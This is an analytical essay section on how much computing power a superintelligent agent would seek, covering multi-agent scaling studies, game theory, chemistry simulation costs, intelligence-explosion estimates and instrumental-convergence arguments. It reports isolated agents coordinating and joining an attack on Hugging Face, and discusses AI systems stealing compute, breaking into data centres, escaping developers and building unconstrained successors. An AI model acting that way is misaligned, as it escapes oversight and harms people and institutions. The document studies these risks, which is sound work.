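Financial work suits a team of agents because its parts are largely separate. One agent can read company filings while another follows news about regulation, and the coordinator combines what they find. In Minecraft, each step depends on the last. A single agent making a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team split the same task among three agents, with one looking up the recipe, one checking the inventory and one crafting, even though the recipe was available at once and every agent could already see the inventory.

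Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents tend to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. In office work, however, decentralised teams did better than a single agent that succeeded 62.9 per cent of the time. The statistical support is also weaker than the researchers suggest when they call this their most robust finding. The result they cite from their strictest test shows only that success depends on how hard the task is for one agent. The term that tests whether this difficulty changes the effect of adding agents was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for having only six benchmarks.

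Mistakes spread most easily in independent teams, where no agent checks another's work. By one measure, based on the extra work that coordination failures caused, these teams amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold in centralised teams. Independent teams failed on 63 per cent of tasks and single agents on 53 per cent, or about 1.2 times as often, so the 17.2 figure doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Centralised teams left out necessary information and contradicted themselves less often than single agents did. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who should do what, which affected 12.4 per cent of their work.

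The number of reasoning turns also grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7, so doubling the team more than tripled the turns. Extending this trend to ten agents gives about 157 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. At the study's average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, that would leave only about 30 tokens per turn.

These results are weaker evidence about extra hardware because the total budget was fixed. They measure the effect of dividing the same computing power among more agents, whereas a system with more hardware could give each new agent a full budget. The budgets were also tiny compared with the millions of tokens in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, so messages used an unusually large share of them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may coordinate better.

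In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, the most efficient team was also small. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book on software projects, in which he argued that adding people to a late project makes it later. The number of tokens each agent used fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose. A larger team might still finish sooner or produce a better application.

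Much larger groups can form without anyone planning them. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Rivals that predict each other

A rival, unlike a river, may change its plans if it expects an agent to predict them. Suppose thieves are stealing pumps from two depots, one with 30 pumps and one with 10, and the flood system has a single guard. If the guard always watches the larger depot, the thieves take the 10 pumps from the smaller one. If the system predicts this and moves the guard, thieves who predict the move take the 30 pumps from the larger depot.

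The system can avoid this by choosing at random which depot to guard. If it guards the larger one three nights out of four, the thieves get an average of 7.5 pumps a night whichever depot they target. They can't do better, however much computing power they have, unless they can find out where the guard is. The system can work out how often to guard each depot with one line of algebra.

More computing power helps the system do better than this only if the thieves are predictable. If it could always tell where they would go, it would lose no pumps. But if they also choose at random, and go to the larger depot one night in four, the system loses an average of 7.5 pumps a night wherever it puts the guard.

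Most conflicts are too complicated for either side to calculate the perfect mixture of strategies, so looking further ahead than a rival can still bring an advantage. But extra computing may add little, because each further step of reasoning about what the other side expects can multiply the computing needed, as in chess, and the lead disappears if the rival buys as much hardware. A system also cannot fully simulate an equally large rival that is simulating it in return, because the simulation would have to contain a complete copy of the system.

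Rivals may also gain from cooperating. Suppose two valleys have dams on rivers that meet at a town, and the town floods if both dams release water at once. Each dam's operator would like to release first. In one equilibrium the first operator always does, and in another the second always does. An operator with more computing power can find both equilibria, but may still not know which one the other operator expects.

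The valleys could instead let a public coin toss decide who goes first each time. Neither would gain by ignoring the result, since that would flood the town they both want to protect. This is called a correlated equilibrium. For a game in which everyone chooses once, a computer can find one in polynomial time, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes, even when finding a Nash equilibrium would be much harder. The valleys would then have less need for faster computers than for a signal they both trust.

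## Designing technology

So far, the flood system has worked with the pumps, crews and embankments that the valley already has. It could also design something new, such as a light barrier that two people can put up in an hour. A good invention might help more than any improvement in planning, because it changes which plans are possible. But a design helps nobody until someone has built it and shown that it works, and most of that work happens outside the computer.

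Design is usually iterative. The system proposes candidate materials, simulates each one, and selects the most promising. A laboratory makes those and measures how they behave in water. The system then compares the measurements with its predictions, corrects its model, and proposes a new set.

Computing speeds up every step except making and measuring. Suppose one round of design and testing takes 100 days, 20 for computing and 80 in the laboratory. By Amdahl's law, even instant computing would make each round only 1.25 times as fast, so ten rounds would still take 800 days. The system would save more time by using the extra computing power to reduce the number of rounds. If more accurate simulations cut the number from ten to three, the project would take 300 days, even if each round still took 100.

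### Screening before building

Simulation saves laboratory work by ruling out bad candidates. Suppose one candidate material in 1,000 would make a good barrier. A laboratory that picked candidates at random would have to make about 1,000 for each success. If a simulation accepts 90 per cent of the good materials and 1 per cent of the bad ones, then from 100,000 candidates it accepts 90 good and 999 bad. The laboratory then has to make only about 12 for each success.

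Running more candidates through the same simulation wouldn't improve that ratio, just as making more attempts doesn't make an imperfect checker more reliable. The system could use extra computing power to run a more accurate simulation instead. If that simulation accepted only 0.1 per cent of the bad materials, nearly half of the materials it accepted would work. The amount of computing power needed depends on the simulation method.

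### Larger molecules

To predict how a material will behave, the system has to calculate how electrons hold the material's atoms together. Electrons repel one another, so an exact calculation has to treat them all at once. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so chemists use approximations instead.

The most common method is density functional theory, or DFT. It uses the density of electrons at each point in space, which is much simpler than describing how every electron's position depends on all the others. *Are neural scaling laws leading quantum chemistry astray?* (2025) explains that DFT is exact in principle, but chemists have to approximate one small part of the energy. The accuracy varies widely with the approximation they choose.

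A more accurate method, CCSD(T), starts from a rough solution and adds corrections for the way electrons avoid one another in pairs and in threes. According to *Accelerating CCSD(T) on Graphical Processing Units (GPUs)* (2025), a calculation must account at least partly for the effects among threes to reach "chemical accuracy", an error of no more than 1 kilocalorie per mole.

The table shows how much larger a molecule each method could handle with more computing power. The growth rates for the first four methods come from *Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry?* (2025). N measures the molecule's size.

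| Method | Work grows as | Size with 10 times the computing | Size with 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | N^3 | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| Hartree–Fock | N^4 | 1.8 times | 5.6 times |
| MP2 | N^5 | 1.6 times | 4.0 times |
| CCSD | N^6 | 1.5 times | 3.2 times |
| CCSD(T) | N^7 | 1.4 times | 2.7 times |

Among the last four methods, the more accurate ones usually scale worse. DFT doesn't fit this pattern, because it scales better than Hartree–Fock, the simplest of the four, and is usually more accurate too.

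*Hybrid HPC-Quantum Simulations* (2026) gives the example of a system of 500 atoms. DFT might take a day on a cluster of computers, while CCSD(T) would take longer than the age of the universe. DFT's running time grows as N^3 and CCSD(T)'s as N^7, where N is usually the number of mathematical functions that describe the electrons. A calculation may use ten or more of these functions for each atom, so N could be 5,000 for this system. CCSD(T) would then take N^4 times as long as DFT, or about 1.7 trillion years. A million times the computing power would let CCSD(T) handle a molecule only 7.2 times as large in the same time.

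Chemists have found ways to reduce the computation. Electrons mostly affect others nearby, so a program can ignore many distant pairs. Researchers also run CCSD(T) on small molecules and use the results to train models that need less computing power, some of which come close to its accuracy. They run each CCSD(T) calculation once and reuse the result many times.

### Learning from measured proteins

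Laboratories had already made the measurements for proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. A direct simulation calculates the forces on every atom and updates the atoms' positions in steps of about 10^-15 seconds. Simulating a thousandth of a second therefore takes about a trillion steps, and many proteins take longer to fold.

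Google DeepMind's AlphaFold skips these steps. Its developers trained a neural network on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. The network also compares each protein with related proteins in other species, because two positions in the chain that tend to change together probably touch in the folded shape. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted many structures about as accurately as experiments could, and far more accurately than earlier programs had by using more computing power. Like the learned weather models, it depended on decades of earlier work, but here most of that work was done in laboratories, and more hardware could not have replaced it.

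Newer systems design proteins that don't exist in nature, and laboratories have tested some of them. DeepMind's AlphaProteo, from 2024, designs proteins that bind to a chosen target. For seven targets, between 9 and 88 per cent of its designs worked, depending on the target, and for an eighth none did. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported that its Chai-2 model had designed antibodies for 52 targets, with at most 20 designs for each. About 16 per cent of the designs bound to their targets, which the company said was more than a hundred times the success rate of earlier computational methods. Half of the targets had at least one successful design.

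There is less evidence for materials. Microsoft's MatterGen, described in *Nature* in 2025, designs crystals to have chosen properties. Researchers made one designed for a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals and measured 169. A single sample can't show how often such designs succeed.

The protein figures come from the developers and measure only whether a molecule binds to its target. At a 16 per cent success rate, a laboratory has to make about six designs to find one that binds, which it can do quickly. Turning that molecule into a drug takes years, because researchers still have to find out whether it is safe and works in patients.

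### Amodei's limiting factors

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes a way to think about delays like this. The essay describes what might go well with a system that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and runs as millions of copies. Economists ask how much output one more worker or machine would add, and Amodei suggests asking the same about intelligence. He calls the answer the "marginal returns to intelligence". A laboratory that has run out of time may gain little from another idea, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot.

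Amodei lists five factors that could hold back a very intelligent system. Experiments take time, because cells and animals develop at their own speed and one experiment often depends on the result of the last. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where clever theorists can't choose between their theories without a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. People impose constraints through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Finally, physical laws limit things like the speed of a signal and the number of transistors on a chip.

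Many of these limits weaken over time, though physical laws do not. A system that has to wait for an animal experiment today might later develop a test in a dish to replace it, or help build a particle accelerator to supply missing data. Amodei therefore expects the other factors to hold intelligence back severely at first, and less as it finds ways around them.

Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology, and that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. The same people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. This argument is somewhat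 persuasive, but it relies on hindsight. Biologists in the 1980s knew about thousands of other natural mechanisms, and a cleverer researcher would still have needed experiments to find out which were useful.

### Complements and substitutes

Economists have a formula for how far one input can make up for a shortage of another. Let T be the amount of thinking that goes into a research project and E the number of experiments, with both equal to 1 at the start. If the two matter equally, output is:

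Y = (½T^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the number of experiments limits output no matter how much thinking is added. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of T × E. The table shows how output changes when thinking increases and the number of experiments stays the same.

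| Elasticity σ | Output with 100 times the thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 1.26 times | 1.26 times |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and laboratory work, is below 1, more thinking alone can raise output only up to a ceiling. A system may still gain a lot from more computing power, depending on how far below 1 σ is. At 0.83, output can rise a great deal before reaching the ceiling. At 0.5, a hundredfold increase in thinking brings output almost to the ceiling, and the system should then spend its next pound on laboratories.

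### More code, fewer new programs

Researchers have measured strong complements in software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

AI tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. Lines of code rose about 17-fold. But developers worked on only 50 per cent more projects and put out only 30 per cent more releases (finished versions). In four large app stores, new apps became more common, but their total use didn't increase.

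Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that must follow, such as code review. In the simple formula above, that value would cap the gain at 26 per cent, though their own model has several stages that feed into one another. The study wasn't randomised, but the researchers found no sign that adopters were speeding up before they started using the tools.

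These figures describe AI that still depends on people to check its work. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports Demirer's advice that companies should move resources to the later stages of a project. Better AI could take over some of those stages. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes more efficient AI, which does more of the same work with each machine, from more capable AI, which also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If tasks are complements, the tasks left to people soon limit the gains from efficiency alone. A superintelligent system would leave people very few tasks in software, though it still couldn't create demand for the apps.

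### Experiments that run on computers

In AI research, most experiments are also computations. Researchers test an idea by training a model with it and seeing whether the model improves. A system whose AI research was limited by too few experiments would therefore have more reason to acquire computing power, whereas a materials designer with the same problem would want a laboratory.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that time. If the two inputs are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using far more computing per employee.

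When wages rose by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, companies' computing per employee rose by about 2.6 per cent, an elasticity of 2.58. But AI models also grew enormously, and an experiment on a small model may not show what will happen in a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version of the analysis, which counted how many experiments close to the size of its largest models each company could run. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them instead of switching to more researchers. The resulting elasticity is −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

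The second estimate has a serious weakness because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs, though the two figures may define training differently. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

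Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that hardware will restrict AI research less than most economic estimates suggest. Those estimates come mainly from industries such as manufacturing and put the elasticity of substitution (σ) between about 0.45 and 0.87, which implies that unlimited thinking could speed up progress by a factor of 2 to 100. But they are usually based on settings where the ratio of workers to machines changed only about twofold, whereas automated AI research could change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

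Forethought also questions whether large experiments are essential. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments near the size of the largest runs. If those experiments had been a strict bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is a good argument against an elasticity near zero, at which extra researchers could not have made up for the missing experiments, but a weaker one against a value such as 0.8.

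### Getting more from each experiment

Better reasoning can also reduce the number of experiments a project needs. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 possible ingredients makes the barrier material crack. Testing them one at a time could take 999 batches. A cleverer researcher could find it in ten by giving each ingredient a different ten-digit binary number. The first batch contains every ingredient whose first digit is 1, the second contains every ingredient whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each digit of the bad ingredient's number is 1 if the corresponding batch cracks and 0 if it doesn't.

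The laboratory can run all ten at once, so this design also removes most of the waiting. But ten yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, and nine only 512, so no amount of intelligence could guarantee an answer from nine. The answer must also wait until the cracks appear, even if that takes a year. The method needs clear results and only one bad ingredient, and real research seldom meets these conditions.

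AI researchers can make similar savings. Forethought's list includes designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early, and learning from smaller models. If a better algorithm halves the computing that a model needs, researchers can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same machines. Forethought concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, and gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that AI could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that if AI did set off such an acceleration, there would be about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of progress in under one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years' progress in that time. These numbers are judgements, since nobody has yet run AI research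 with vastly more thinking available.

### Returns on reinvestment

A system that improves algorithms or chips gets back some of the computing power it used, which it can use to look for further improvements. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to reduce the training time of language models by 1 per cent. Whether such gains compound depends on how much each one contributes to the next.

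Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. For self-improvement, k is the size of each gain relative to the one before it. If the first gain is worth 100 and k is 0.5, the next gains are worth 50, 25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 200. If k is 1.1, each gain is 10 per cent larger than the last, and the gains keep growing until some resource runs out.

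Yudkowsky gives arguments for different values of k. If performance rises only with the logarithm of computing power, reinvestment adds almost nothing. A thousand units of work return log(1,000), or about 6.908. Adding that to the original work raises the return to log(1,006.908), or about 6.915, an increase of 0.1 per cent. The argument for a value just above 1 is that the world economy already reinvests its discoveries and grows roughly exponentially, and one AI would be a small part of it. The argument for a much higher value is that human evolution didn't need ten times as long for each large gain in intelligence, and an AI, unlike people, could also rebuild its own mind. Evolution is a poor guide to engineering, though, and Yudkowsky offers these arguments as a starting point for more precise models.

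Gains with the same k can build up at very different speeds. The first reactor, in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and took two minutes to double its output because it relied on a small share of neutrons that arrived late. Without that delay, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. A system can change its software or rent more machines within hours, but a new chip takes months to make and a new chip factory takes years to build. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three types of intelligence explosion* therefore treats software, chip technology and chip production as separate loops. Yudkowsky's fastest scenario starts with improvements that need no new factories, including buying or stealing access to existing computers.

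### Whether the loop sustains itself

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to put numbers on the software loop, with hardware and human labour held constant. They measure AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The strength of the loop is:

r × u × s

Here u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. The return to research, r, is the percentage improvement in algorithms that eventually follows from 1 per cent more research effort. The last number, s, converts better algorithms back into points on the index. If the product of the three is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one and progress accelerates without any other help.

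Algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1. Based on past models, s is about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if u is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

The estimate of u comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Evidence from early 2025 didn't clearly show that AI helped programmers, while Anthropic's staff later estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. The strength of the loop is then about 0.56, so each point gained leads to roughly another half a point.

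This result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, and research effort still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the strength of the loop about 1.2, enough for the loop to sustain itself. But the fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With a twofold gain and tenfold algorithmic improvement, the strength would fall to about 0.6.

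An average over 16 points can also obscure a recent change. If productivity had doubled over just the last four points, u would be about 0.17, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect u to be rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Such an acceleration could also be brief. If AI can improve only a part of training that uses half the computing, for example, Amdahl's law limits the total gain to a factor of two. A data shortage could also stop the loop, although Forethought looked for one that would and found no convincing case.

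Better algorithms may also need more hardware before they are useful, as in the comparison of transformers with older designs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which A is the quality of the algorithms, T is the training compute, and a model's capability is:

C = min(A, T) × T

If algorithm quality (A) and hardware (T) are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because the system lacks the hardware to use the better algorithms. Raising T to 100 as well increases capability to 10,000, so ten times the hardware gives a hundred times the capability. If capability worked this way, a system that had greatly improved its own algorithms would have a strong reason to get more machines. But developers kept buying larger machines, and that may be the only reason they found algorithms that suit large machines. A system that couldn't get more hardware might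 look for algorithms that work better on the hardware it has.

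## How much computing power an agent would go on to acquire

A superintelligent system could have a use for more hardware without being any danger to people, just as a town's flood engineers can use a bigger computer. The argument that it would acquire a dangerous amount rests on four claims:

1. More computing would still improve at least one of its decisions.
2. The improvement is worth more than the hardware, the delay and the resources diverted from other uses.
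3. Nobody can stop the system from getting the hardware.
4. The hardware competes with people for energy, land or a habitable temperature.

How much computing power an agent would go on to acquire depends largely on how the value of extra computing compares with its cost. A system whose goal is to prevent floods everywhere will almost never run out of questions whose answers could change what it does, but the next improvement in its decisions may be worth less than the electricity it takes.

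### How the best amount depends on the returns

By the stopping rule, an agent should add hardware until the next unit is worth only as much as it costs. Let C be the number of units of computing power, c the cost of each unit, and V a measure of how much is at stake. If returns are logarithmic, the benefit is V ln C. The next unit then adds about V/C, which equals c when:

C = V/c

The best amount therefore grows in proportion to the stakes, even though each unit helps less than the one before. If V is a million times c, the agent should buy a million units. Its total spending is always V, so if the price of hardware halves, it buys twice as much.

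Now suppose the benefit has a ceiling and follows V(1 − e^(−C)), so that each unit removes about 63 per cent of the remaining shortfall. The next unit adds about Ve^(−C), and the best amount is:

C = ln(V/c)

If V is a million times c, this is only about 14 units. The table adds two intermediate cases, in which the shortfall shrinks as a power of the computing used. For example, the error of a Monte Carlo estimate shrinks like 1/√C.

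| Benefit | Best amount if V/c is 1,000 | If V/c is 1 million | If V/c is 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| V ln C | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| V(1 − 1/√C) | 63 | 6,300 | 630,000 |
| V(1 − 1/C) | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| V(1 − e^(−C)) | 7 | 14 | 21 |

If a goal has a best possible result, the first row overstates how much hardware the agent would want. Many of the measured curves look logarithmic, which seems to favour that row, but logarithmic returns on such a goal must eventually end. For example, no test score can go above 100 per cent, and no plan can save more homes than the valley contains.

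Better algorithms also affect these agents differently. Suppose a new method makes every unit of hardware do ten times as much. With logarithmic returns, the benefit becomes V ln(10C), which is V ln C plus a constant. The next unit is worth the same as before, so the agent still buys a million. With the exponential ceiling, the best amount falls from 14 units to 1.6, so on these curves a better algorithm reduces demand most for the agent that would have bought little anyway.

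### Buying hardware against a rival

A rival can make an agent want much more hardware, even when the benefit has a ceiling. In the chess records, a tenfold increase in computing power added 242 Elo points. By the Elo formula, a player with A units of hardware then has this expected score against a player with B units:

A^0.605 / (A^0.605 + B^0.605)

Suppose winning is worth a million times as much to an agent as one unit of computing power costs. If its rival has one unit and can't get more, the agent should buy about 4,000 units, which gives it an expected score above 99 per cent. Beyond that, another unit would raise its expected score too little to be worth buying.

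If the rival can also buy hardware and wants to win just as much, neither can stop so early. When both have A units, one more unit adds about 0.605/(4A) to a player's expected score, so each keeps buying until it has about 0.15V/c units, or 151,000. Each spends 15 per cent of what winning is worth and still has an expected score of one half. The best amount is again proportional to the stakes.

An agent that removed its rival would need much less hardware, but people would be no safer. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent system would want to stop people from building others that could compete with it. Bostrom is less sure what an agent would do among others of equal power. If those others had already secured the available resources, an agent that arrived later might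 have nothing left to acquire.

### Dividing resources between thinking and acting

An agent that acquires resources doesn't have to turn them into computers. Suppose it has a fixed stock R, uses C of it for computing, and uses the rest for pumps, steel and crews. If computing makes those other resources more productive, its output might be:

C^g × (R − C)

The number g measures how much computing helps. If g is 0.1, ten times the computing makes each pump and crew 26 per cent more productive. Output is highest where its slope with respect to C is zero, which gives:

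C/R = g/(1 + g)

For g = 0.1, the best share for computing is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Even with g = 1, which would make computing as important as everything else together, the best share would be only half.

The share stays the same however large R becomes, so an agent with a thousand times the resources should have a thousand times the computing power. The agent also has a strong reason to acquire more resources, because at the best split, doubling R multiplies output by 2^(1 + g), or 2.14 when g is 0.1.

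With the exponential ceiling, output is (1 − e^(−C)) × (R − C), so an agent with a million units should put about 14 into computing and the rest into acting. Such an agent might want to cover the planet with factories and build very few data centres. That would be no better for the people living there than covering it with data centres, so showing that a system wouldn't need many computers doesn't show that it would be safe.

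### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom argues that a goal that looks small can still lead an agent to acquire resources without limit. One reason is that acquiring more resources could take very little effort. A von Neumann probe is a spaceship that can build copies of itself wherever it lands. Once a system has built one, it has done most of the work of reaching every star its copies can get to. Even an agent that cared about a single planet could then easily build computers in other solar systems and ever stronger defences around that planet.

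In the formulas above, this means c falls towards zero and the best amount rises without limit, though it can rise very slowly. With the exponential ceiling, the stakes would have to be about 10^43 times the cost of a unit before the agent wanted even 100 units.

Bostrom's most extreme example is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check would help less than the last, but the agent would keep checking, and acquiring resources for more checks, unless something else served its goal better.

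As Bostrom says, this works only if the extra checks have no relevant downside. Suppose there is a 1-in-10 chance of a mistake, and each check removes 90 per cent of the remaining chance. Getting the hardware for each check also carries a one-in-a-billion risk of losing the paperclips, perhaps because it prompts somebody to confiscate them. The eighth check reduces the chance of a mistake by nine in a billion. The ninth reduces it by only 0.9 in a billion, which is less than the risk it adds, so the agent should stop after eight.

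An agent that values the future less than the present won't necessarily stop expanding either. With a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a benefit in 100 years counts for less than 1 per cent of the same benefit today. But Bostrom points out that the agent discounts the resources needed to launch a probe in 100 years by the same factor. If a probe is worth launching now, a similar one will be worth launching then.

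Discounting matters more when an agent pays now and benefits later. If an agent discounts at 50 per cent a year, hardware that takes ten years to pay off has to return about 58 times what it cost. Bostrom accepts that a very high discount rate could stop a system from investing in a technology.

A deadline has a similar effect. If the flood system's only job is to protect the valley this week, a chip factory that takes years to build is no use to it. A short deadline is therefore good protection against the system covering the planet in new computers. But the system could still rent or steal existing machines, so the deadline does little to prevent a break-in at a data centre.

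### One goal that never runs out

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligent system's goals would all be limited. They expect present training methods to produce a system with a great many strange goals that nobody intended. *Can the AI be satisfied*, another part of the supplement, compares such goals with human wants. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but most people don't stockpile oxygen. The same people might, however, keep improving the world for as long as they saw easy ways to do it. Someone who wants both air and a better world is never fully satisfied, because the second want has no end.

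By this reasoning, a system could meet nearly all its goals with the output of one nuclear power station and still want the rest of the universe for the last goal. It might also never be certain that it had achieved a goal, or it might want to protect something forever against aliens that could arrive in millions of years. Even a system that only wanted a particular car to be red could use extra energy to make sure it was red and that nobody could paint it blue.

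The reasoning holds if more resources always help a little and the agent loses nothing by taking them. Otherwise, whether the agent keeps acquiring them depends on the size of its unmet want. If it barely cares about an endless goal, V is small, and even a modest loss could stop it from taking more. An endless goal also doesn't always require more computers. Protecting a red car, for example, may depend more on walls than on processors.

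A system with thousands of goals might have some that favour people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this would probably still turn out badly, because the system could want to keep people around without wanting them to live well.

### Lazy machines

If the danger comes from a system trying too hard, perhaps developers could make it lazy. *Laziness in AI* suggests an agent that tries to minimise the computation it uses for planning. It would prefer simple plans, which people might find easier to understand and react to. In the formulas above, this penalty on computation raises c. With logarithmic returns, raising c tenfold reduces the best amount of computing power to a tenth.

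However, *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* argues that a lazy AI could create a second system that isn't lazy, much as a very lazy person might build a servant who works hard. The penalty could also cover the second system's computing, but then somebody would have to define exactly which machines count, and a superintelligent system would be good at finding gaps in the definition.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that developers could, at considerable expense, train a system to avoid excessive effort. They predict that this would be a superficial fix that would fail in a system capable enough to cure cancer. Their main reason is that a mind that pushes the world in one direction is simpler than one that pushes only a little and never builds anything that pushes harder.

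Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess program Stockfish in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Stockfish plays for every pawn, and a version that gave pawns away once it was sure of winning would be more complicated to build. The example is fair, but it also supports the opposite view. Stockfish never tries to get a bigger computer, because it searches only through chess moves. A system can therefore be relentless within a narrow range of actions without doing anything outside that range.

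Competition may be the stronger argument against relying on laziness. *Can we just make it lazy?* points out that customers won't want an AI that puts little effort into their requests. Yudkowsky says that if a system escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and never bothered anyone, its developer would count it as a failure and build another. One system's modest use of computing power would therefore be little evidence of how much the next would acquire.

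### A proof about regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to express these intuitions mathematically. Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the final state of each region. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that returns all the resources it uses and at some point produces extra resources. Solar panels are an example, because they eventually return the energy used to make them.

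Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider an agent that doesn't care what happens in a certain region. Suppose the agent can get more resources from the region than it uses there, and those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without outside resources. They prove that every optimal plan then extracts resources from the region. The result also holds if the agent does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the greatest difference the region's state could make to its utility.

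In the paper's example, each region is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting for more than others. It can burn a cell to get one unit of energy, which ruins the cell permanently, or use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose people live in a region that reads 1010 and like it that way. If the agent is indifferent to the region and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns nearly all the cells. If it gives the region a lot of weight, it tries to fill it with 1s, which would also destroy the pattern the people like.

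Benson-Tilsen and Soares's proof is about resources such as matter and energy. The agent in their model finds the best plan without any effort, so more computing power couldn't improve its decisions. They leave the incentives of agents with limited computing power, including any incentive to get more of it, to future research. How much of its resources an agent would turn into computers remains an open question.

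### Some power and a catastrophic amount of it

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that proofs like this one don't establish the conclusion people draw from them. The danger argument requires that agents pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and this doesn't follow even if power may be useful for many goals and many agents may pursue some of it. He says that he would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank even if it were safe, because fairness and other people's welfare also matter.

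Thorstad finds it unsurprising that an agent with no concern for people would take their resources, just as a coffee drinker grinds beans every morning. The result for agents that do care about people concerns trade-offs, and philosophers already know many ways to resist harmful ones. An agent could follow rules against certain acts, avoid large risks, or have a bounded utility function, which limits how much any outcome can be worth. Designers could also tell it to ignore any plan that people would probably judge catastrophic.

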